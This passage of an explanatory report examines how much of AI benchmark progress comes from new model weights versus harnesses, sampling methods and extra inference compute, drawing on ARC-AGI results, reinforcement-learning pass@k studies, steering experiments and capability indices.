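| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. Its weights were the same in both cases, so the 37.2-point difference came from the harness. More reasoning helped a great deal with the Standard harness and hardly at all with the Provider Adapter, where there was little left to gain. The Provider Adapter result was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

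With the Standard harness, Astra did better with no private reasoning than with a little. The foundation doesn't explain why. One guess is that a model without private reasoning works things out in its visible reply, which this harness keeps.

The official semi-private scores cover three of the four combinations of model (Sol or Astra) and harness (Standard or Provider Adapter). With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, so Astra's new weights made a large difference even with the harness that had hampered Sol. There is no semi-private score for Sol with the Provider Adapter, so we can't calculate how much the harness's effect depends on the model. Sol's 38.3% can't be used instead because it comes from the public games.

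Some of that difference probably came from better notes. For each game, Astra invented a compact notation to record the positions of objects, the rules it had found and the moves it planned. ARC Prize had seen other models do something similar, but Astra's notes were more precise and denser. The newer model was better at using the context in this way.

### Lost information that an agent can't look up again

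In *When the Harness Decides Success*, Lencevicius (2026) tried to separate the parts of the Provider Adapter by running Gemini 3.8 Flash on four public games and changing the harness in steps.

| Old messages | Invitation to take notes | Private reasoning kept | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | Yes | No | 9.2 |
| Summarised | Yes | No | 63.1 |
| Summarised | No | No | 36.3 |
| Summarised | No | Yes | 71.8 |

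Summarising old messages instead of deleting them accounted for most of the improvement, even when the model didn't keep its private reasoning. But when the model wasn't invited to take notes, keeping that reasoning seemed to compensate. These results are shaky because each average uses one run per game, and Lencevicius chose games on which the two official harnesses were already known to give very different scores. Two runs of one game with the same harness scored 18 and 58, and replacing a failed run elsewhere changed an average from 49.7 to 36.3.

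He also ran a much better controlled test. A small model, gpt-6-luna, was given a fact early in a task and needed it later to choose among ten options. With the full history, it always chose correctly. When the harness deleted the fact but let the model look it up again, it was right in all 200 cases. When the fact was deleted and the model couldn't look it up, it was right in 15 of 200, about as often as chance.

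This may explain why coding harnesses often perform so similarly. A coding agent that forgets a file's contents can reopen the file, using some extra tokens, but a player who forgets what an earlier level revealed about the rules often can't go back to that level. If so, how much a harness matters would depend on whether the task itself includes a record that the agent can consult.

### Perfect scores from harnesses designed by people

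People have also built much more elaborate harnesses for ARC-AGI-3. One of them, Tycho, can have the model write a program that simulates the game, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan moves. Tycho scored 100 on every public game with Opus 5, and *Tycho* (2026) reports the same score with GPT-5.6 Sol. *VISTA* (2026), whose harness works with images of the games, reports 100 with Opus 5 and 99 with Sol.

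With the same weights, Sol has scored 13.3%, 38.3% and 100% on the same 25 games. The gain to 100% has a different source from OpenAI's gain. People who already knew these 25 games wrote advice into the harness to build a simulation and test it, which is a strategy for solving this kind of game. ARC Prize has published a program that gets 100% by replaying human moves, which shows how little a perfect public score can mean. None of these harnesses has an official score on the semi-private games.

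An elaborate harness doesn't guarantee a high score either. On ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, where people submit their own results, some systems with memory, tools or several cooperating agents scored 5.2%, 12.3% and 20.5% on the public games. The entries use different models, so their scores don't isolate the effect of the harness. *Tycho* provides a better comparison because it ran several models in its own harness. Opus 4.8 scored 88.49 and its successor, Opus 5, scored 100, so the newer weights still helped even though the harness already contained a good strategy.

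Astra seems to need less of this human help. ARC Prize also tested it with a harness that let it write and run code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, added rules for combat, modelled the guards' patrols and checked its predictions against what happened. People had built much the same method into Tycho for earlier models. A method that one model gets from its harness may therefore be in the weights of its successor. ARC Prize had predicted in *ARC-AGI-3* that the best general ideas from independent harnesses would eventually become part of the companies' own models, as had already happened with written reasoning.

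## Do new weights add abilities or make existing ones easier to use?

When a successor model solves a problem its predecessor failed, it may have gained an ability or may just be using an old one more reliably. A single score isn't enough to distinguish these possibilities. If further training only makes the model more likely to give answers it could already produce, users could in principle get part of the gain from the old weights by running them more often or choosing better among their outputs.

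Most of the evidence concerns reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, mainly in mathematics and programming. Developers first pretrain a network to predict a vast amount of text, which produces a base model. They then train the base model on these problems, usually with GRPO, a method that makes the more successful attempts more likely.

### Many attempts at the same problem

Researchers look for hidden abilities by giving a model many tries. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

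pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 5% chance per attempt fails 64 times in a row with probability 0.95^64, or about 4%, so its pass@64 is 96%. Since nobody knows p, researchers draw n attempts, count the c correct ones, and work out what share of all possible sets of k attempts would include a correct one:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

With one correct answer in four attempts, three of the six possible pairs include it, so the estimate of pass@2 is 50%.

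Allowing more attempts per problem can reverse which of two models scores higher. Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems 5% of the time, while its trained version always solves six of them and never solves the other four. With one attempt per problem, the trained model scores 60% and the base model 5%. With 64 attempts, the trained model still scores 60%, but the base model scores 96%.

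The 64 attempts help a user only if something can recognise a correct answer, because about 61 of them are wrong. Running a Tarn program shows whether it crashes. For a question without such a test, the user could take the most common answer, but that loses much of the benefit. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested the small open model Qwen3-4B-Base on 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. With 16 attempts per problem, the model produced at least one correct answer for 30.0% of the problems, but its most common answer was correct for only 16.7%. After reinforcement learning, the model got 19.3% right on a single attempt.

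### Base models that overtake their trained versions

The dispute largely goes back to *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared models before and after reinforcement learning. It tested Qwen2.5 models and Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics, and other Qwen-based models on programming and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems when given few attempts at each. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the original models caught up and usually went ahead. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, an original model with 32 billion weights scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts.

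One experiment followed Qwen2.5-7B through GRPO training on competition problems. The table shows the percentage solved.

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

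With one attempt per problem, training quadrupled the model's score on the problems it practised. With 256 attempts per problem, the model solved slightly fewer of them than before training. On new problems, most of the single-attempt gain came in the first 150 training steps, while the score with 256 attempts kept falling as training continued.

The trained models also solved almost nothing that the base models couldn't. The base model found the answers to 23 of the 30 AIME problems from 2024. The trained model found 19, all of which the base model had found too. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved 20, only one of which the base model hadn't solved. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model limits what the trained model can solve. They found that distillation, which is fine-tuning a model on solutions written by a stronger one, was an exception.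 A distilled version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B clearly beat its base model at every number of attempts.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, offer a mechanism for such a limit. GRPO gives each attempt a value

A_i = (r_i − r̄) / σ

where r_i is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, r̄ is the average for the group of attempts at that problem, and σ is their standard deviation (plus a tiny constant that prevents division by zero). If every attempt fails, every r_i equals the average, every A_i is zero, and the problem teaches the model nothing. A problem that the model solves 1% of the time produces such a group in 92% of cases when the group has eight attempts. Training therefore learns most from problems the model can already sometimes solve.

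### Lucky guesses, longer training and a teacher

A base model could reach the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one for about 23% of problems. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, which the models solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. Luck doesn't seem to explain most of the base models' successes, though the AIME sample is very small. Luck is a less likely explanation for the programming results, because a guess rarely passes a whole set of tests.

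Other studies are more favourable to reinforcement learning. Cai and colleagues cite Wen and colleagues (2025), who find that it encourages correct reasoning if the measure considers the reasoning as well as the final answer. They also cite ProRL (2025), which reports that longer, carefully controlled training can expand what a model can solve. This last finding matters for commercial models, since 450 steps on a small model is a modest amount of training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) mentions an estimate that companies could scale up this kind of training tenfold every four months, although it expected that pace to last little more than a year.

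Two studies from 2026 found that ordinary reinforcement learning did little to expand models' abilities. In the larger run by Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3-4B's AIME score at 256 attempts was 61.6% before training and 61.4% after it. Cai and colleagues measured an average change of −0.5 points across five models and three tests, but results varied widely by model. Training raised Qwen3-8B's score on all three tests, in one case from 12.2% to 36.7%, and lowered Llama 3.1 8B's on all three, in one case from 73.6% to 55.4%.

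Cai and colleagues then added a teacher. In each of three rounds, they fine-tuned the model on the teacher's worked solutions to 20 problems it had rarely or never solved, then continued reinforcement learning. The average score at 256 attempts rose by 9.8 points over the original models. Of 538 cases in which a model had never solved a problem, 226 became solvable, while about 38 that had been solvable no longer were. Because the teacher supplied new information, this result fits the earlier finding about distillation and doesn't show what reinforcement learning can do unaided.

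The models may already have been able to solve some of those 226 problems. One of the five, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, had already been trained for long reasoning but scored 0% on its first attempts at AIME 2024. Qwen3-8B reached only 23.3% and 12.2% on two years of AIME with 256 attempts, while Zhang and colleagues measured 68.3% for the base version over four years. If the test set-up held the models back, for example by cutting off long answers, training may have taught them to work within that set-up as well as to solve the problems.

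### Getting better answers by sampling

If training mostly shifts probability towards good answers that a base model already produces, software might do the same without training. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) raises the probability of each complete answer to the fourth power and rescales the results so they add up to 1. An answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

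Lowering a model's temperature, the usual way to make it less random, sharpens the probabilities of one token at a time. This can favour different answers than sharpening the probabilities of whole answers would. Suppose an answer can begin with A, which leads to a single answer with probability 0.4, or with B, which leads to three answers with probability 0.2 each. Raising the probabilities of the openings to the fourth power makes the model choose B about 84% of the time (0.6⁴ against 0.4⁴), while doing the same to whole answers makes it choose A about 84% of the time (0.4⁴ against 3 × 0.2⁴). In mathematics, B might be an easy opening that leads to several weak attempts.

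No computer can list every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate the result. Their software writes a block of text, picks a random point, rewrites everything after it, and compares the two versions' probabilities to decide which to keep. It does this ten times per block and generates nearly nine times as many tokens as an ordinary answer. The extra inference compute helps without anyone having to recognise a correct answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on MATH-500 and on HumanEval, a set of programming problems.

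| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH-500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

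Power sampling nearly matched training for the Qwen models in mathematics and beat it in programming. But the training used only mathematics problems, and it barely helped Phi even in mathematics. Lowering the temperature, which requires no extra computation, produced 60% to 80% of power sampling's gain on MATH-500.

Power sampling did much worse on harder problems. Zhang and colleagues compared it with a base model run at a fairly low temperature. On MATH-500, it recovered 18% to 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning, depending on the model. On AIME, it did no better overall than choosing the most probable token every time, and the share of responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. Newer versions are more efficient. *Power-SMC* (2026) reports comparable accuracy at 7 to 40 times the speed, and Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, save computation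 by rewriting mainly around points where the model is uncertain.

### Borrowing a few decisions

Zhang and colleagues also combined a base model with its trained version. Both models predict the next token of the same unfinished answer. If their most probable tokens differ, the software takes the next token from the trained model, and otherwise from the base model. The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, but the combination achieved 90.5% of the trained model's single-attempt gain over the base model on AIME.

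Forcing the base model to start with "Alright", as the trained model habitually did, raised its score from 10.0% to 13.2%, about a third of the total gain. The other choices are harder to copy. The trained model wrote "Wait" much more often, usually before checking something, but a fixed rule that inserted "Wait" at likely places cut the base model's score to 4.5%. In a sample of successful answers, three quarters of the borrowed tokens were ordinary changes of wording. So the base model could continue well from a good choice, but the new weights supplied the ability to make the right choice at the right time.

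Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, instead changed the base model's activations, the numbers passing through its network. They sorted the trained model's reasoning into 5 to 15 kinds of step, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each kind, they found a vector that made the base model more likely to take such a step when added to its activations. They used the trained model to determine which vector to add and when.

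In four Qwen2.5 models, steering recovered about 76% of the gain from reinforcement learning, averaged over three mathematics tests. The largest model's score on MATH-500 rose from 61.1% to 81.8% with steering, compared with 95.8% after training. Steering with random vectors made the models worse. For models trained on a stronger model's solutions, steering recovered only 11% of the gain, which agrees with the results from repeated attempts.

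Still, the title's claim that base models know how to reason is a bit strong. Venhoff and colleagues fitted the vectors to the trained model's output and tested only mathematics, with fairly short answers. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) reports that a vector taken from a base model made a reasoning model go back and reconsider its steps, but didn't have this effect on the base model itself. The base model had the internal pattern but didn't use it for that purpose. Steering and borrowing tokens also don't remove the need for the successor, because both require running its weights alongside the old ones.

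### Training thirteen numbers

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) adjusted a model's weights by training only 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes. These numbers control how strongly to apply fixed patterns of change built from the model's own weights and random numbers. Training them with reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K from 76% to 91%. Fine-tuning them on worked solutions raised it only to 83%.

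Twenty-six bytes can't hold much mathematics, so the model must already have had most of what it needed. The size of the gain is less certain. In a second comparison, which takes its untrained score from another team's evaluation, the same model scores 88.2% on GSM8K untrained and 91.8% with 13 trained numbers. Part of the 15-point gain may therefore come from details such as the prompt or the answer format. Averaged over six tests, most of them harder, the model scored 40.3% untrained, 50.1% with 13 trained numbers, 53.2% with 196, and 55.2% after training all 7.6 billion weights. The specialised Qwen2.5-Math-7B needed larger changes, and training 196 numbers gave it only 29% of the gain from full training.

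On GSM8K, Qwen models needed fewer trained parameters than Llama models at every scale, and Morris and colleagues suspect that Qwen saw similar problems during pretraining. Much of the evidence that abilities are already present comes from Qwen models doing mathematics, so a small change may bring out less in other models or subjects.

### What pretraining adds

There is much less doubt that pretraining adds abilities. A network with random weights practically never writes a correct proof, so it has no proof-writing ability to elicit. Facts are an even clearer case. A model that finished pretraining before Tarn existed could produce the name "open_chart" only by guessing, no matter how many attempts it made.

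In a rough comparison of Qwen3 models, the 8-billion-weight base model and the 4-billion-weight model after reinforcement learning both scored 19.8% on AIME with one attempt. With 256 attempts, the larger model scored 68.3% and the smaller one 61.4%. Better pretraining seems to have raised both scores and reinforcement learning only the one-attempt score, but the gap at 256 attempts is only about eight problems.

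The boundary between the stages isn't sharp, because developers can also teach new material after pretraining. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* argues that later training mostly brings out what pretraining put in. It compares the base model to a racing car's chassis and engine, which a team keeps for the season while improving everything else. But it acknowledges that later training can teach new skills, and that it's hard to tell when a skill is entirely new. In one project, mathematics scores kept improving as the number of training examples grew to 14.3 million, although most of the gain came early.

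### Successors built on the same base

A successor model has new weights but may share its predecessor's pretrained base. Interconnects quotes Dario Amodei as saying that most of the improvement in Claude 3.6 and 3.7 came from training after pretraining, while Anthropic was still working on stronger base models. It also reports that the average score of the open model OLMoE Instruct rose from 35 to 48 in its second version, with most of the pretraining unchanged. GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5 on many tasks even though it probably used less training compute. Epoch AI attributes this to OpenAI's focus on the later training of a smaller model, and estimates that the new methods could reach a given performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute.

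If such a successor mostly makes existing abilities easier to use, the old weights could match some of its gains through repeated attempts, but the number needed depends on how rarely they succeed. If p is the chance of success on each attempt, a 95% chance of at least one success takes roughly 3/p attempts. That is about 60 attempts if p is 5%, and 30,000 if p is one in ten thousand. Tasks with several steps can take far more. If a Tarn program needs four steps and the old model gets each right 5% of the time, it gets all four right once in 160,000 attempts, so a 95% chance takes nearly half a million. A successor that gets each step right 90% of the time succeeds on the first attempt 66% of the time, so it would be odd to say that the old model already had the ability.

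But if a harness can test each step before the next one begins, the old model needs only about 86 attempts per step, or 350 in total, for the same 95% chance. The old weights can therefore substitute for new ones with far fewer attempts when people or programs can check the work step by step.

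## Do the largest benchmark gains come only with successor models?

Nearly every step up on charts of AI progress coincides with the release of a new model. However, these charts can show a gain between releases only if somebody retests the old model, so they don't establish that someone with an old model must wait for the next one to see improvement.

### Records set by new releases

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. In Epoch AI's table from September 2026, GPT-4, released in March 2023, has 126.2 points, and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, has 162.5. Sixteen other releases held the highest score in between. GPT-4 held it longest, for 352 days. Since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year, compared with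 6 for models without reasoning training.

By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174, according to Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's figures. GPT-4 has 122 points in this later version of the index. Epoch recalculates the whole index when it adds models and benchmarks, so scores from the two versions can't be compared directly.

METR's time horizons, which measure the length of task that a model completes half the time, show the same pattern. They rose from about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 214 minutes for GPT-5 (before a correction that lowered recent values by up to 20%) and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, though METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting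 harder to measure. Swapping harnesses made no significant difference to the time horizons of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which suggests that most of the growth in time horizons came from the models.

The newest releases also brought large gains. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% on the programming benchmark FrontierSWE v2, up from 56.3% for Fable 5.1. On RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, the score rose from 27.6% to 64.9%.

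OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on GDPval v2, OpenAI's internal test of long professional tasks, while using 22% fewer output tokens. If OpenAI's own figures are right, extra written reasoning can't explain the successor's gain.

### What one score per model leaves out

The ECI cannot show a model improving after its release. Aigazine, a news site, reports that Epoch now uses each model's best result across all settings. Suppose someone found a much better way to run GPT-5 a year after its release, and Epoch included the result. The higher score would appear on the chart at August 2025, when GPT-5 came out, and would look like a gain from new weights.

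Some of the records may not have needed new weights at all. Five belong to OpenAI's Pro versions, which spend more computation on each answer. Epoch's September table lists them separately from the standard versions:

| Model | Standard version | Pro version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 147.06 | 147.51 | 0.45 |
| GPT-5 | 150.00 | 150.29 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5.2 | 153.31 | 155.07 | 1.76 |
| GPT-5.4 | 156.49 | 158.55 | 2.06 |
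| GPT-5.5 | 158.67 | 161.71 | 3.04 |

GPT-5.4 Pro scored about as well as the standard GPT-5.5, so users who could afford Pro had roughly the standard successor's performance seven weeks before its release. This evidence isn't conclusive. OpenAI doesn't publish the models' weights, so outsiders can't check that GPT-5.4 Pro and the standard GPT-5.4 share them. Epoch also puts the uncertainty on most of these scores at about two or three points in either direction.

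The two largest steps in the record are even harder to interpret. OpenAI's o1-mini beat the previous record by 6.6 points in September 2024, and o1 added another 6.0 in December, while no other step exceeded 3.2. Both models were in the first generation of reasoning models, which combined new training with much more inference compute, and the index can't separate the two effects. Epoch AI dates a 90% acceleration of the index to April 2024 and notes that it roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning.

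New models often come with new software. To demonstrate Fable 5.2, an Anthropic engineer had it coordinate more than 1,000 copies of itself for eight days, and they produced a working operating system. Comparing that result with what a single copy of Fable 5.1 can do in an afternoon would reflect differences in the number of copies and the running time as well as in the weights.

Comparisons between companies have similar problems. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* notes that OpenAI's comparison of GPT-6.2 Astra with Fable 5.2 on one benchmark used different reasoning settings, and that the scores covered 122 tasks for one model and 113 for the other. Reported scores for a single model also vary. Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* gives GPT-6 Astra 64.6% on the research benchmark Terminal-Bench Science 0.1, while Hindustan Times later gave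 it 68.1%. If both figures are for the same weights, the 3.5-point difference came from a change of settings, a different harness or chance.

### When is one gain larger than another?

Even with perfect data, we'd need to decide what "largest" means. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no scale of AI capability has equal steps. Each degree on a thermometer marks the same increase in heat, but going from 90% to 95% on a benchmark may take more or less ability than going from 40% to 60%, and we can't tell which from the percentages. We can therefore use scores to rank two models fairly well, but not to measure how much better one is.

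METR's scale has the same problem, even though it uses minutes. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, without assuming that difficulty rises by the same amount with each tenfold increase in the time a task takes a person. Among tasks that take people between about 2 and 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. A model's time horizon can therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

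A large gain on benchmarks may also be a small gain at work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on actual tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two models at the top of Epoch's own index. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that from June to October 2026, the length of real research tasks that AI could complete inside OpenAI grew far more slowly than METR's chart would have predicted. He compares messy company work with tidy test tasks, so the two lengths may not measure the same thing. His criticism still applies to anyone who treats a record score as proof that a successor is much more useful.

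### A fair test

A fair test would keep running one old model as harnesses improve, then run its successor with the latest harness. The old model's improvement would measure the gain from software, and the successor's lead over it with the same harness would measure the gain from new weights.

Suppose the old model solved 30% of a set of tasks at release and solves 50% with the newer harness, while the successor solves 65%. A chart of releases would show a single jump of 35 points on the day the successor came out. The test would show that 20 of those points were available to users of the old model. (Testing the successor with the old harness as well would reveal whether the split depends on the order of the upgrades.)

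Such a test needs tasks that are new to both models and to the people who build the harness. Both models need the same inference compute budget, and someone has to adapt the new harness to the old model, since a prompt written for one set of weights can work badly with another. Open models are the safest choice, because a company can withdraw an old model that it hosts. The test should also report results with and without outside documents, to separate gains due to better software from gains due to better information.

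When both the model and the harness change, the overall gain doesn't show how much each contributed. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (Moghe and Chin, 2026) describes two systems that a developer named Berman built for the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1. His 2024 harness scored 53.6% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a revised version scored 79.6% with Grok 4 in 2025. We'd need the score of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the 2025 harness to find out how much of the 26-point gain came from the revision.

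In METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster, using either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, assigned at random. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Both groups could add their own knowledge and guidance, so the new model's advantage persisted even when a person was helping the old one. But the advantage was in speed, since people with the old model reached the same result when given almost twice the time.

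### Harness gains on ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2 gives some of the clearest evidence of gains between model releases. Each task has a few pairs of coloured grids that illustrate a hidden rule, and the system has to apply the rule to a new grid. People average about 60%. The table combines scores from *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) and Journal du Net with Johan Land's result from a system he built on existing models.

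| System | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro with a harness from the company Poetiq | 54% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.8% |
| Johan Land's system, early February 2026 | 72.9% |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think, days later | 84.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 90.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% |

Before February, the highest score on the public leaderboard was GPT-5.2 Pro's 54.2%. Land's system scored 18.7 points higher without anyone training a new model. Gemini 3 Deep Think then beat Land's system by 11.7 points. The larger gain in those weeks came from a harness, although GPT-5.2 Pro is only a rough baseline for a system that used several models. Deep Think also uses extra computation on each answer, so its 11.7-point gain may not come entirely from new weights.

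Land's lead lasted only days, however, and Opus 4.6 came within about four points of his score without a special harness. A single OpenAI model later reached practically the same score as Poetiq's method, which revised its solutions repeatedly at a cost of about $30 per task. By September, two ordinary commercial models had scored 90% or more. Good harnesses achieved some of these gains earlier, but new models raised the scores further.

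Google's AI co-mathematician is another system built around a model. In May 2026, it scored 48% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems. To measure the harness's contribution, we'd have to subtract the underlying model's own score on the same problems with a similar amount of computation. Without that score, we can't tell whether the harness supplied most of the ability or added a few points to a strong model.

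### From 15.5% to 67.25% with the same model

Moghe and Chin made that subtraction possible for ARC-AGI-1, the easier predecessor of ARC-AGI-2. They ran the open model DeepSeek V3.2 on all 400 public tasks in four ways without changing its weights.

| Method | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| One direct answer | 15.50% |
| Written reasoning before the answer | 30.00% |
| Separate stages for finding the rule and writing a program | 57.50% |
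| The same, with new searches after failures | 67.25% |

In the third method, five copies of the model study the examples separately and take notes. Another copy reads all the notes and writes a program that should turn each input grid into its output. The harness runs this program on the examples, compares its outputs with the correct ones, and uses the results to choose which two answers to submit. The fourth method lets the model go back and ask for new ideas when its program fails. The model did this in about three quarters of the tasks that only this method solved.

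The harness contained no solutions. A smaller test with Qwen3-235B showed a similar pattern, so the gain doesn't seem peculiar to DeepSeek. But a typical user would gain less than 52 points. Moghe and Chin switched off DeepSeek V3.2's built-in reasoning mode in every run, and the harness may have replaced part of what that mode would have provided. The tasks are also public, while ARC Prize's official scores come from hidden ones.

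Opus 4.6, which has newer weights, still scored higher, with 93.0% on the official version of the test at $1.88 per task. DeepSeek with the best harness solved fewer puzzles but cost $0.62 per task, so the older model might be the better purchase for some users.

### Measuring a harness in training compute

It's hard to compare 52 points on grid puzzles with 8 points on a mathematics exam. Davidson and colleagues tried to solve this problem in 2023 by converting both into training compute. Suppose a model trained with compute C scores p, and an enhancement such as a better prompt raises its score to p*. Let C′ be the compute needed to train a model that scores p* without the enhancement. Then

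compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

If a prompt helps as much as training with five times the compute, its compute-equivalent gain is 5.

In one example from Davidson and colleagues, a model wrote many solutions to mathematics problems and a second model, the verifier, picked the best. A better way of training the verifier added 8 points. From other results, they worked out that 200 times as much training compute would add 20 points. If every doubling of compute adds the same number of points, the better verifier was equivalent to about 8 times as much training compute (200^(8/20)).

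Davidson and colleagues found that most enhancements improved performance on suitable benchmarks as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would. If developers increased training compute fivefold every year, an enhancement equivalent to a 5-fold increase would match one year of growth, and one equivalent to a 30-fold increase would match about two.

Many of those enhancements changed the weights through fine-tuning, but the ones relevant to our question left the model unchanged. On SuperGLUE, a set of language tests, showing the model a few solved examples helped as much as using more than 26 times the training compute, though it helped less on other benchmarks. Asking the model to think step by step helped as much as using more than 9 times the training compute on many tests. LATS, an agent that tries several approaches and reflects on the results, matched the gain from more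 than 10 times the training compute on the programming test HumanEval, but it used about 80 times as much computation per problem.

The result depends heavily on the benchmark. If ten times more training compute adds b points, an enhancement that adds Δ points has a compute-equivalent gain of

10^(Δ/b)

If a tenfold increase in training compute adds 10 points to a test score, an enhancement that adds 8 points is equivalent to about 6 times the compute. If the tenfold increase adds only 2 points, the same enhancement is equivalent to 10,000 times the compute. A very large multiplier may therefore mean only that extra training compute does little for that test. Davidson and colleagues estimated that fine-tuning a Google model on scientific papers was equivalent to 5 times the training compute on the school math problems of GSM8K and 1,700 times on the harder MATH benchmark. They considered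 some of their highest estimates implausible.

The measure doesn't apply to some tasks. A model without a browser can't look up today's exchange rate however much compute goes into its training, so no value of C′ exists. We also can't multiply the gains from several enhancements together, because two methods may correct the same mistakes. A gain may also change as models grow. Fang and colleagues later measured the benefit of retrieval in a similar unit, and it seemed to shrink with larger models.

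Davidson and colleagues suggested tracking the best available gain over time, which would show how fast old models can improve. Eli and Joel, working with the risk-assessment organisation SaferAI, tried to estimate this trend from published results. They got only very rough numbers and concluded that experiments were needed. One of their main uncertainties was how well several enhancements combine.

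### Does the next model absorb the harness?

If each successor model learned to do what its predecessor's harness had done, a harness would only give users those gains a few months early, and they would then discard it.

This has clearly happened with step-by-step reasoning. In 2022 and 2023, users had to ask for it in the prompt. Developers then trained models such as o1 to write out their reasoning without being told, which made that instruction mostly unnecessary. The same may be happening to the strategy in Tycho, the harness people designed for ARC-AGI-3, since GPT-6 Astra wrote much the same kind of simulation by itself.

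Developers can also deliberately train a harness's gains into the weights. Davidson and colleagues describe an experiment in which models wrote programming puzzles and solutions, ordinary software ran the solutions, and the models trained on those that passed. In a related test, training a small model on a larger model's solutions raised its score from 7.5% to 21.5% when the solutions were unchecked, and to 38.2% when software removed the wrong ones. The checking program was part of the harness during data collection, but the small model didn't need it after training to keep the benefit.

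But a better model can also make a harness more valuable. Davidson and colleagues report that larger models often gained more from enhancements such as step-by-step prompting, and that small models struggled to learn to use tools. The difference between OpenAI's standard and Pro versions on the ECI grew from less than half a point with o3 and GPT-5 to 3 points with GPT-5.5. Given Epoch's margins of error, this trend is only suggestive, but it's the opposite of what we'd expect if new models were making the Pro versions' extra computation unnecessary. GPT-6 Astra still gained 37 points on ARC-AGI-3 when its harness kept the model's private reasoning.

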